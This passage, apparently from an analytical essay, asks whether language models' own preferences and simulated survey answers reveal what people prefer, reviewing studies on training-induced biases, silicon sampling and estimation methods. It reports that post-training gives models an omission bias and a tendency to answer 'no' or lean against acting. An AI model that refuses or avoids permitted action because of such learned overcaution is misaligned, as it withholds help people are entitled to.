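Pooling answers over many wordings can recover some of the information that collapse hides. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the questions, the error of the pooled imitations fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The added variety was partly informative, because the correlation between the imitated and real differences between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68.

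### Leanings that training installs

A stable leaning may still come from the wrong source. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models from 2024 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. People tend to judge causing harm by acting more severely than allowing it by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people did. They were also more altruistic when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

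404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it only required leaving things as they were, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and worded the questions two ways, asking about doing something and about not doing it. According to 404 Media, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

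*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. This is good evidence that post-training can create a bias that the pretraining text did not, though it comes from only one family of models. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to match what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. The advice people rate highly could easily differ from what they would do themselves. For example, a person who would intervene in a friend's quarrel might still give a higher rating to an adviser who counsels restraint.

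A reluctance to act also appears in more recent models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether an action, such as using a tool, was appropriate. Under each of five wordings, at least 15 of them leaned against acting. The study then reversed the question so that the cautious answer was "yes". Seven models still leaned against acting under all three reversed wordings. Four others, including three from the Qwen3.5 family, switched sides every time because they had favoured the word "no" rather than caution.

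Developers can install political leanings in the same way. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained small base models on survey questions to which the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They mixed the two groups' answers, varying each group's share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. Versions of the same base model sided with Democrats on between 0 and 99 per cent of the questions where the model's answer matched one party's. All versions had the same pretraining text, so the later training had overridden it on these questions.

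The trained models exaggerated the mix of views in their training examples. If 70 per cent of the examples took one group's side, the model typically sided with that group on more than 70 per cent of the questions it had trained on. Its answers to other questions shifted the same way, but by less, so a leaning can spread to subjects the developers never included. Smaller models trained on the first model's output from ordinary tasks also picked up its leanings, though those tasks included no opinion questions. Letting a model reason before answering mostly removed the exaggeration, but its answers still followed the mix.

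### The narrow range of default answers

Most people do not lean the same way on broad questions of value, which makes the direction in which models lean matter more. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help. The replies differed along two scales that researchers use to compare values across the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In every country, people's preferences varied widely around the middle of both scales.

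When 21 models wrote their own replies to the same requests in English, nearly all of their scores fell on the secular, self-expressive side. Only 41 per cent of participants had preferences within the range the models covered. For example, someone struggling with a loss may want a reply that draws on their faith, but the models usually give a secular reply about allowing time to heal. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the replies and was right on 80 to 91 per cent of the examples with known answers. Its mistakes could have shifted the figure somewhat but are unlikely to explain such a one-sided result.

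The models could write the missing replies. When a model generated four replies separately, an average of 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional one. When Zhang and colleagues asked for four replies together "that represent diverse values", 60 per cent of the sets did. As in the 70/30 test, asking for several answers at once produced a wider range than asking for them one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare these models with their base versions, so the training text may account for part of the bias. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional values, which suggests that the text matters. But post-training can preserve the bias even if it did not cause it. Developers usually ask people to rate a few model-written replies. If none of the replies mentions faith, a rater who wants faith mentioned cannot show it,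 and the next model will not learn that some people have this preference. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, four common training methods failed to teach models these preferences from replies collected in the usual way, but all four did much better when the replies were deliberately varied.

### What developers are aiming for

Some leanings come from written principles rather than raters. Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with that document. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers, so training does not rely solely on human feedback. Enterprise AI World adds that Claude also uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses. When Claude ranks responses by a principle, the resulting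 leaning would be the same whatever the public thought, unless the people who wrote the principle took public opinion into account.

The constitution also partly supports the idea that a model's judgment is rooted in human writing. Anthropic uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text went into its training. But a model can share people's concepts without sharing their preferences, just as two people can mean the same thing by "courage" and disagree about how much safety to give up for it. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, so reading it isn't enough to work out the model's leanings.

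OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, puts more weight on following instructions. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users in a set order of priority. Its reason is that if models used OpenAI's view of what is good to choose which instructions to obey, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. OpenAI also tells models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that users can override some rules, including those to take an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

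Neutrality on contested subjects is a reasonable aim for an assistant, but a model that declines to take sides on gun laws shows no leaning to use as evidence of what people prefer. If a user insists on a choice, the model may pick a cautious middle option regardless of which side most people are on. It can still report what other people think, so on these subjects it is better to ask directly for an estimate of their views.

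### With and against the direction of training

An installed leaning need not make a model's judgment worthless. How much information remains depends on which answer the model gives. Suppose that on some kind of question, training fixes the answer A with a probability of one half, regardless of what people prefer. Otherwise the model names the majority's choice 90 per cent of the time. The probability that it answers A is then

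- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if most people prefer A
- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if most people prefer B

The model answers A with a probability of 0.95 if most people prefer A and 0.55 if most prefer B, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. An answer of A therefore raises the probability that most people prefer A from 50 to only 63 per cent. The model answers B with a probability of 0.45 if most people prefer B and 0.05 if most prefer A. That ratio is 9, so an answer of B raises the probability that most people prefer B from 50 to 90 per cent.

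Let *f* be the probability that training fixes the answer A, and *r* the probability that the model otherwise names the majority's choice. The two ratios are

ratio for an answer of A = [f + (1 − f) × r] / [f + (1 − f) × (1 − r)]

ratio for an answer of B = r / (1 − r)

The second ratio does not contain *f*. Stronger training makes an answer of B rarer but, in this simple model, no less informative.

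| Probability that training fixes A | How often the model answers B | Probability that most prefer A, after an answer of A | Probability that most prefer B, after an answer of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% | 90% |
| 90% | 5% | 52% | 90% |

We rely on people in the same way. A buyer learns little from a car dealer who recommends a car they are selling, but a dealer who recommends a rival's car is worth listening to.

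The figures in the last column hold only if nothing besides training interferes with the model's answers. If the order of the options decides one answer in ten, some answers of B will be accidents, and accidents will make up a larger share of the B answers as genuine ones become rarer. The 90 per cent figure then falls to 83 per cent when training fixes half the answers, and to 69 per cent when it fixes nine tenths. A surprising answer therefore needs the most careful checking with different orders and wordings.

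Suppose the charity wants to know whether most of its donors would want it to close an old project and spend the money on one that helps more people. Chatbot training seems to favour leaving things alone, so a model's preference for keeping the old project is weak evidence about the donors. A preference for closing it would be stronger evidence, provided the model still preferred closing it when the charity asked instead whether the project should stay open.

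### Correcting for the training

A defender of self-consultation can reply that a known bias can be corrected. If a barometer always reads ten units too high, its owner can subtract ten. Some biases in models' answers can be corrected in a similar way. Suppose a model answers yes to "Should she step in?" in 40 per cent of cases, and yes to "Should she stay out of it?" in 30 per cent. Its answers to the second question imply a yes to the first in 70 per cent of cases. If the model favours "no" equally in both wordings, averaging 40 and 70 cancels the bias and gives 55 per cent.

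Subtracting a model's bias works only if the bias is steady and the answers still vary. When models choose an altruistic option 99.25 per cent of the time, subtraction cannot reveal which of those cases people would have decided differently. A user also cannot work out the size of a bias from a description of the training. In the experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, a second round of training on worked examples with a balanced mix of opinions brought every version of the model back to an even position between the parties, but training on pairs of better and worse answers with the same mix left each version close to where it started.

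Refusal training, which teaches models to decline harmful requests, also has uneven effects. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, had three open models predict how individual Taiwanese voters answered survey questions, then disabled the models' refusals. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points for gpt-oss and 2.3 for Gemma3, and hardly changed for Qwen3.5. If refusal training only distorted predictions, accuracy should have risen. On the sensitive question of independence from China, Gemma3 improved from 12.0 to 18.5 per cent, while gpt-oss fell from 28.2 to 18.6. Disabling refusals may also damage a model in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of refusal training, but they give no support to applying one correction to every model. A user has to measure a particular model's bias by comparing its answers with those of real people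 on similar questions.

The defender can also argue that post-training adds information about people. Human raters state their preferences directly, whereas in pretraining a model has to pick up preferences from whatever people happened to write. GPT-5.4 had been through all of its post-training when it judged the life stories, and its settled choice still matched the majority in an estimated 93 per cent of pairs, so its leanings on that subject remained closely tied to what people want.

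But raters judge an assistant's replies, not the lives, policies or projects that the replies discuss, so their ratings are strongest as evidence of what people like to read. A model's judgment is therefore better evidence on the charity's original question, which of two draft letters its donors would prefer, than on the question about closing a project, because judging whether a letter sounds warm or curt is close to what raters do every day. Even with the letters, the charity should find out whether a model wrote either draft, since models tend to favour text that a model has written.

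## Asking a model what it prefers and asking it what people prefer

The charity with two draft letters could ignore which draft the model prefers and ask it what share of donors would prefer each one. The argument's fourth premise is that the model's own preference would still add information beyond that answer.

Suppose the model estimates an 80 per cent chance (odds of 4 to 1) that most donors prefer draft A, and the model also prefers A. The charity's conclusion should depend on how the model arrived at its estimate.

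The model's estimate may already include its own leaning. Perhaps everything else it knows about donors supports odds of 2 to 1, its own preference warrants a likelihood ratio of 2, and the estimate correctly combines them into odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the charity then multiplied by 2 again, it would count the same evidence twice and get 8 to 1, or 89 per cent.

The estimate may also not account for the model's own preference. If that preference still has a likelihood ratio of 2 given all the model's other information, the charity should raise the figure to 89 per cent.

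Finally, the leaning may have biased the estimate. Suppose the model prefers A only because its training favoured that style of writing. The preference should then get a ratio of 1, but it may still have pushed the odds from 2 to 1 up to 4 to 1. In that case, the charity should lower the figure from 80 to 67 per cent.

The charity sees the same two answers in all three cases, so it can't work out from the answers alone whether to keep, raise or lower the estimate. It needs to know how the model's estimates and leanings have compared with what people preferred on other questions.

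### Describing people and answering like them

Models give different answers when asked for their own judgment than when asked what other people think. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 80 per cent of models' ratings were 2 or lower when the question was how plausible a statement is, compared with 47 per cent when the question was what proportion of people in society hold the view. This doesn't show that the models' answers about society were accurate.

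Asking a model directly what people prefer is usually the better way to learn about a population. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models how groups such as Democrats or women would answer survey questions, and how likely they would be to read certain books. They obtained each model's answers in three ways: recording the probability it gave to each answer letter, having it write 30 answers in a row as if from 30 members of the group, and asking it to state the percentages.

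GPT-4's stated percentages had an average error of 0.229, where the error is the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey. Its lists of 30 answers had an error of 0.278, and the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters had an error of 0.550, which is worse than the 0.363 from assuming that every option was equally popular. The letter probabilities are also the closest of the three to the model's own leaning, because they determine which option it picks.

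For all five models, the lists had between 9 and 44 per cent more error than the percentages. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because even 30 answers drawn from the real survey would have had an error of 0.115. Sampling error can't explain the poor letter probabilities, which were also wrong when the prompt stated exactly how often a biased coin lands heads. Jang and colleagues later got a similar result in their 70/30 test.

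These models are now old, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same pattern in most of the newer general-purpose models it tested on nine behavioural science tasks. Asking a model to state the distribution of people's answers gave a closer match than pooling its simulated answers. Models that were good at one method also tended to be good at the other, which suggests that both draw on much the same knowledge. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, was an exception, ranking second at simulating people's answers and last at stating their distribution.

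A less accurate source can still improve a more accurate one if the two make mistakes on different questions. The comparison in *BehaviorBench* can't show whether they do, because two skills may improve together from one model to the next even if their errors fall on different questions.

### When a choice in the conversation moves the estimate

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, looked for contamination by repeating the best-known experiment on false consensus, by Ross and colleagues. They gave the experiment's four stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. Each model played 40 undergraduates, who differed in name, gender and whether they were Korean or European American.

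The original experiment compared students who had made different choices, but characters from the same model hardly ever chose differently from one another. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, all 40 characters made the same choice. For example, all of GPT-4's characters signed the supermarket's release, while all of Claude's refused.

Choi and colleagues therefore assigned the choices by writing an option into the conversation as if the model had already picked it. They then asked the model what percentage of its peers would choose each option. In three of the four stories, every model gave significantly higher estimates for an option when it had been assigned that option. The difference averaged 11 percentage points across all 16 combinations of model and story, and ranged from zero to 40. In 12 of the combinations, it was smaller than the difference among Stanford students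 for the same story.

Assigning a model a choice is a weak test of whether its own preference affects its estimate of what others would choose, because the assigned option was often the opposite of what the model would have picked. The model may also have raised its estimate to stay consistent with what was already in the conversation, or because it took one student's decision as a sign of what similar students do. Ross and colleagues avoided the consistency problem by having students estimate before they said what they would do themselves.

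Assigning the choices also changes what counts as an error. Some gap was reasonable for the Stanford students, but here every character received both options in turn. The assignment was therefore no evidence about real people, and the ideal gap was zero. The results show contamination by a sentence in the prompt rather than by the model's own leaning.

In a second experiment, added text easily changed the estimates. When Choi and colleagues followed the assigned choice with an argument for the other option, the gap in the supermarket story reversed in all four models. Claude's went from 25.5 points to −29.5. An irrelevant paragraph about unicorns at an ice cream party widened LLaMA 2's gap from 1 point to 37. Having the model reason first reduced the gap in some cases and enlarged it in others.

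Choi and colleagues could also compare free choices in the four combinations where the characters disagreed. GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 showed gaps of about 20 points on the space programme. The gaps for Claude on the speeding ticket and Mixtral on the term paper were no more than 1 point and could easily have been due to chance. The paper counts this as confirmation of its main result, but clear gaps in only two of four cases don't settle the question, especially as only three of Mixtral's characters had chosen the less popular option.

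Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of newer models. Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest that current models can set their own answers aside to some extent, since GPT-5.4's predictions for other countries were closer to the survey results than its own answers were. Anyone who wants both a model's own preference and its estimate of people's preferences should still ask for them in separate conversations, so that the first answer isn't in the model's context when it gives the second.

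### How good a direct estimate can be

The more accurate a model's direct estimates are, the less its own leaning can improve them. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of direct estimates on 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 American women, at least 50 men and about 15 non-binary people had said whether they personally found it toxic. Models and a separate set of people then estimated the percentage of each group that would find it toxic, without seeing any of those answers.

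Amin and colleagues divide the error of such estimates into three parts. *Bias* is how far the estimates miss on average, in one direction. *Variance* is how widely single estimates scatter around their own average. *Correlation* is the extent to which different estimators stray in the same direction on the same item. If somebody averages *k* estimates, the expected squared error is

bias² + correlation × variance + (1 − correlation) × variance / k

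Only the last term shrinks as *k* grows. The other two make up the *shared error*, which averaging cannot remove. Suppose people's estimates have a bias of 10 points, a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.25. A single estimate is then typically off by 22 points (the square root of 100 + 400). The average of ten is typically off by 15 points, and the average of a million by 14.

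For all three groups, one estimate from each of the three GPT models in the main comparison had less error than one estimate from a person. The people tended to underestimate how many members of a group would object to a comment. The models had less bias and much less variance, though some overestimated. Averaging more people's estimates helped at first, but the improvement then levelled off. Asking the same model again helped little because its answers barely changed.

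A model's estimate can even be more informative than the answer of someone who belongs to the group. One member's answer has no bias as a guide to the group, but it can only be yes or no, so it usually lands far from the true percentage. Amin and colleagues' condition for preferring the model is

model's bias² + model's variance < variance of the members' own answers

Suppose 70 per cent of women would call a comment toxic. The variance of their answers is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If the model's estimate has a bias of 20 points and a standard deviation of 5, its mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.0025, or 0.0425. The estimate is then about as accurate as the average of five women's answers (0.21 / 0.0425 is 4.9). In the experiment, one model estimate of women's judgments was about as accurate as the pooled answers of three to five women.

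That advantage depends on how divided the group is. If 97 per cent of women would call the comment toxic, the variance of their answers falls to 0.029. The same model would then do worse than a single woman chosen at random, because almost any woman would give the majority's answer.

People were worse at estimating the judgments of a group they didn't belong to, particularly when women estimated for men. Amin and colleagues suggest that two errors reinforce each other. A man estimating women's reactions may know too few women who object to such comments, which might lower his estimate by 10 points, and projecting his own tolerance onto women might lower it by another 10. The squared bias is then 20², or 400, twice what the two errors would contribute if they were unrelated. This explanation only partly fits the results, since men estimating for women showed the smaller increase in error.

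GPT-OSS-120B, the model in this comparison, was about equally accurate for men and women. Amin and colleagues argue that a model learns about a group mainly in pretraining and learns to turn that knowledge into a number mainly in post-training, so errors in the two are less likely to point the same way. They call their evidence for this soft.

Models did worse on less common groups and, often, on more narrowly defined ones. In a second set of ratings, about the safety of chatbot replies, all 16 models had higher error for college-educated Black and Latino women than for college-educated people overall. But several did better on young men with little education than on young people overall.

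A model that knows roughly how many people object to each comment can also have a low average error for every group, even if it can't tell the groups apart. Amin and colleagues therefore checked whether human and model estimators could predict which comments two groups would judge differently. For men and women, the best models did about as well as people. For men and non-binary people, the correlation between predicted and real differences was 0.31 for human estimators from those groups, and between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the models, including GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting.

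### When the model's own verdict replaces the estimate

Repeated estimates from one model hardly differ, so most of their error is bias. The model's own leaning would be useful if it revealed the direction of that bias. Some of Amin and colleagues' results suggest that the bias comes from the model's own standards.

Amin and colleagues compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models. After post-training, average bias rose from 1 point to 10 for Gemma 3 12B and from 2 to 9 for Ministral 3 14B. The post-trained models still had less error on single estimates because their answers varied much less. Training a model to be careful about offensive language could plausibly make it expect other people to take offence too. The researchers consider this explanation for the increase in bias consistent with the figures but do not claim to have isolated it as the cause.

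The clearest contamination appeared when models reasoned before answering. One comment contained the sentence "MEN ARE TRASH", and Qwen3 32B had to estimate what percentage of non-binary people would find it toxic. It reasoned that non-binary people are not men and so are not the target, and answered 42 per cent. The real figure was 89 per cent. The model had judged whether the comment met a definition of toxicity for that group instead of estimating how many of its members would call it toxic. Amin and colleagues call this *criterion drift* and found it in all the reasoning they inspected, which came from Qwen3 and GPT-5.4 models.

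Drift sometimes improves estimates. In the examples analysed, reasoning lowered the estimates. This helped Qwen3 8B, whose estimates had averaged 79 per cent without reasoning when the true figure was 63. It hurt Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano, whose estimates were already slightly too low at 61 and 59. More detailed instructions also shifted the bias, sometimes from one side of the true figure to the other. Adding three worked examples with the real percentages made GPT-5.1 less accurate.

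Amin and colleagues did not ask the models for their own view of each comment, so they could not check whether the errors followed the models' leanings. But if a model's reasons discuss whether a comment is toxic and never mention how people react, its estimate is probably its own leaning expressed as a percentage. Adding the leaning to such an estimate would count it twice. The charity can look for the same sign in a model's reasoning about its letters. A reason such as "draft A has a clearer structure" supports a judgment about the letter, and is evidence about the donors only if they care about structure.

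### Answers that are more popular than predicted

A person's own answer to a question and their prediction of how others will answer can each contain information the other lacks. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses both to find the right answer to a factual question when the majority may be wrong.

Most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because they know it as a large, historic city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. Almost everyone therefore predicts a big majority for yes. If people predict on average that 75 per cent will say yes but only 60 per cent do, then "no" has more support than expected. The method picks this "surprisingly popular" answer, which is correct in this case.

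The reasoning behind it compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60 per cent of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 per cent if it were. People who are unsure which world they live in will predict something between 60 and 90. The actual yes vote will fall below their prediction if Philadelphia is not the capital and above it if it is.

The method made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It helped most with the capitals, where it cut errors by 48 per cent. On general knowledge questions, where people mostly predicted a fairly even split, it cut errors by 14 per cent.

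The method is not much use for estimating preferences. If the question is how many people would choose the happy life, the vote already answers it, and the predictions can't reveal any hidden fact. The method also requires a crowd that predicts its own votes. A model's direct estimate is a prediction about people, but its leaning is not one of those people's votes, so a gap between the two doesn't mean what it would for a crowd.

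A crowd of models could in principle predict one another's answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this, but instead of asking models for predictions, it calculates them from how often each model agreed with each of the others in the past. This version of the surprisingly popular method did worse than a majority vote in a simulation with two options and four models that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time. The majority was right 85 per cent of the time, and the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 per cent of the time.

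A small example from the paper shows why. Two models are always right and two answer at random. When both random models give the wrong answer, the vote is tied two to two. The reliable models' votes are predictable because they always agree, so the method picks the wrong answer, which is less predictable. Ai and colleagues therefore reverse part of the calculation, basing the predictions on the answers the models did not give. This version was right 90 per cent of the time in the simulation. With four real models from 2024, it beat the majority vote by only about one point or less on three collections of questions.

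### An experiment with two predictors

Election researchers have compared people's preferences with their predictions. American surveys have long asked voters both whom they intend to vote for and who they think will win. Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, used the answers to forecast 345 state results in presidential elections between 1952 and 2008. The candidate most respondents expected to win the state won it in 81 per cent of cases, while the candidate most intended to vote for won in 69 per cent.

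They then combined the two to forecast candidates' shares of the vote, and the most accurate combination gave more than 90 per cent of the weight to expectations. A voter's expectation already draws on the voter's own intention and on what friends and family have said, so intentions add very little once a forecaster knows what voters expect. Rothschild and Wolfers calculate that voters answered as if they had polled twenty friends.

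In this human case, the estimate already includes the preference. That gives some reason to expect the same of models on subjects that people often discuss and poll. But the result may not carry over to models, because a voter's stated intention is one real vote, while a model's leaning may summarise many people's writing.

The same comparison would settle the fourth premise for a given model and kind of question.

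1. Collect several hundred pairs of options on which nobody has published a poll, and have a random sample of the target population choose between them.
2. Ask the model which option it prefers, in both orders and several wordings. In separate conversations, ask it what share of the population would choose each.
3. On half of the questions, find the weights *b* and *c* that make this formula fit the real shares best:

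   share for A − 50 = b × (estimate for A − 50) + c × leaning

The leaning is 1 if the model prefers A and −1 if it prefers B. The fourth step is to use those weights on the other half and check whether the predictions are more accurate than with the estimate alone.

The first weight, *b*, corrects estimates that are generally too cautious or too extreme. Without it, if a model's estimates were always too close to 50 per cent, its own leaning could look informative only because the leaning and the estimate usually favour the same side.

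The second weight, *c*, measures what the leaning adds to the estimate. If *c* is zero, the estimate already includes any information the leaning provides. If it is positive, the leaning provides information that the estimate lacks. If it is negative, the model's own preference has influenced its estimates too much, much as in Krueger and Clement's experiments with the people whose errors followed their own answers. Suppose *b* is 1 and the model estimates a share of 60 per cent for the option it prefers. The best prediction is then 60 if *c* is 0, 66 if *c* is 6, and 54 if *c* is −6.

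The experiment needs many questions because the leaning's effect may be small. With 400 questions and predictions that typically miss by 15 points, the standard error of *c* would be about three quarters of a point if leanings and estimates were uncorrelated, and about one point if their correlation were 0.7. A hundred human respondents per question would be enough, since their sampling error of about 5 points is small compared with the model's prediction error.

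No published study appears to have run this test on a language model. Liu and colleagues' comparison of single answers with stated percentages is similar, but the models gave the single answers on behalf of a country, and the study did not combine those answers with the percentages. The life stories that GPT-5.4 judged could also be used for this test if somebody asked the model what share of Americans would choose each life. Newer models may have been trained on the published results, so testing them would require new stories.

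The answer could well differ by subject. On gun laws or religion, a model has read many polls and its training discourages it from taking sides, so its leaning is unlikely to improve on its estimate. A positive weight is more likely for the charity's letters, because the model can compare two drafts directly but has read no text that states what percentage of donors would prefer one to the other.

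The charity could try the test on its own past letters, but with 40 earlier pairs the uncertainty in *c* would be about 3 points, so the test could detect only a large effect. Without such a record, the charity should start from the direct estimate. If the model estimates that most donors would prefer A but prefers B itself, the disagreement is a good reason to show both drafts to a few donors.

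## Majorities, distributions and individuals in simulated surveys

A charity without a survey of its donors could also use silicon sampling, in which a model plays several hundred of them. This collects imitations rather than the model's own leaning. Both often settle on a single answer, but researchers have compared imitations with real people on many more kinds of question than they have the model's own leaning. How well the imitations match depends heavily on what the researchers wanted to know, because the same model can be right about which option is more popular and badly wrong about how popular it is.

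### How a simulated survey works

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 repeat part of the World Values Survey that 2,012 people in Singapore had answered.

1. They turned each real respondent into a short description with 14 characteristics, such as age, religion, job and home language.
2. They set the scene. The prompt told the model that the year was 2020 and that a researcher from an institute in Singapore had come to ask for its views.
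3. They added the survey's questions, with numbered options, and asked for answers in the role of the person described.
4. They did this 30 times for every description, which produced 60,360 simulated respondents.
5. They pooled the answers and compared them with those of the real respondents.

The simulation cost about 600 dollars. A second version, in which the model answered all the questions at once instead of a few at a time, cost half as much and was about as accurate. On 24 of the 27 questions about immigration and ethics, the averages from the two versions were wrong in the same direction, so most of the error had little to do with how many questions the model saw at a time.

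Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They thought of a model as reflecting many patterns of ideas and attitudes, so a description of a person would bring out the pattern typical of similar people.

### Which message works better

Researchers often test a message by showing it to one random group and not to another, then comparing the groups' average answers. The difference is the message's average effect.

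In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American experiments of this kind. The real experiments had almost 120,000 participants and measured 469 effects. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gave a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation stayed high for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just recalling results.

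GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Bickley points out that its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Researchers could therefore use it to predict which message would probably work better, but not whether the difference would be large enough to matter.

Average effects are easier to estimate because any error that applies equally to both groups cancels out. Suppose 20 per cent of donors give after a charity's old letter and 24 per cent after a new one, but a simulation predicts 50 and 58 per cent. Both predictions are at least 30 points too high, and the simulated effect is 8 points instead of 4, but the simulation still ranks the letters correctly. If the charity knew that the model usually doubles effects, it could halve the 8 points to get the true effect.

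This may also explain the somewhat higher accuracy that Bickley reports for white and Republican samples, even though simulated opinion surveys tend to do worse with Republicans. A model can misjudge where Republicans stand on a vaccine and still predict how far a message will move them.

GPT-4 is an old model, but Ashokkumar and colleagues also got strong correlations from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Correlations were lower for a second collection of 606 effects, from 15 very large studies that each compared many messages or programmes. Pooled expert forecasts did no better on these effects.

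More complicated effects are harder for models to predict. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. An interaction means that an effect depends on something else, as when a photograph in a fundraising letter persuades new donors but annoys loyal ones. Accuracy also varies with topic and setting. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78 per cent of published field experiments, but did worse on those about gender or set outside the West.

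### From comparisons to percentages

When a model estimates what share of people hold an opinion, there is no second group to cancel its errors. The first results still looked good. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Tastes without distinction* that the voters Argyle and colleagues simulated with GPT-3 had a 39.1 per cent probability of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40.4 per cent for the real respondents.

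In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues reported that every average in their own simulated survey fell within one standard deviation of the real one. This is a lenient test. If half of people rate a politician at 25 out of 100 and the other half at 75, the real average is 50 and the standard deviation is 25, so a simulated average of 30 would pass. Their simulated respondents also varied much less than real people, and the simulated data often led to different conclusions from the real data about how ratings depended on characteristics such as age or race.

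Newer models still have these problems. In the Singapore study, GPT-5.4's average answers differed from people's by about 0.4 standard deviations, which Lam and colleagues consider moderately good. But its answers varied less than people's on all 27 questions, and their standard deviation was on average only 24 per cent of the human one.

One question was whether theft is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). All 60,360 simulated respondents answered 1. The real average among Singaporeans was 1.33. Every other answer is at least one point higher than 1, so at most 33 per cent of them can have given one. The model therefore gave the majority's answer, but its sample included nobody from the minority.

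The model also got the majority view wrong on other questions. Lam and colleagues asked whether immigration gives asylum to political refugees, scoring "disagree" as 0, "hard to say" as 1 and "agree" as 2. Singaporeans averaged 0.52, so at most 26 per cent of them agreed, while the simulated respondents averaged 1.76, so at least 76 per cent of them did. The model may have answered about immigration in general rather than about Singapore.

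A model that gives one typical answer for each kind of person also exaggerates the differences between groups. If 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men prefer A, a simulation that gives everyone their group's typical answer will show every woman preferring A and every man preferring B, which turns a gap of 20 points into one of 100. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that, in tests at the Pew Research Center, simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), which covers the same project, reports that the simulation was especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults.

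### What survives when the percentages are wrong

Ma and colleagues had three models from 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, simulate 9,249 Americans who had said which of 17 musical genres they liked to listen to. The real respondents liked 24 per cent of the genres on average, while the simulated ones liked between 40 and 46 per cent. In GPT-4.1's simulation, 82 per cent of respondents liked folk music, compared with 19 per cent of the real ones. In DeepSeek R1's simulation, 89 per cent liked gospel, compared with 26 per cent of the real ones.

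These simulations also exaggerated group differences. With age, income and other characteristics held equal, women are about 11 percentage points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals, but the gap in the simulated data was about 56 points. Uneven coverage of groups in the training text does not seem to explain most of the errors. Across all genres, the simulations were slightly less accurate for white, richer and better-educated people, although uneven coverage should make them more accurate for the groups that write the most.

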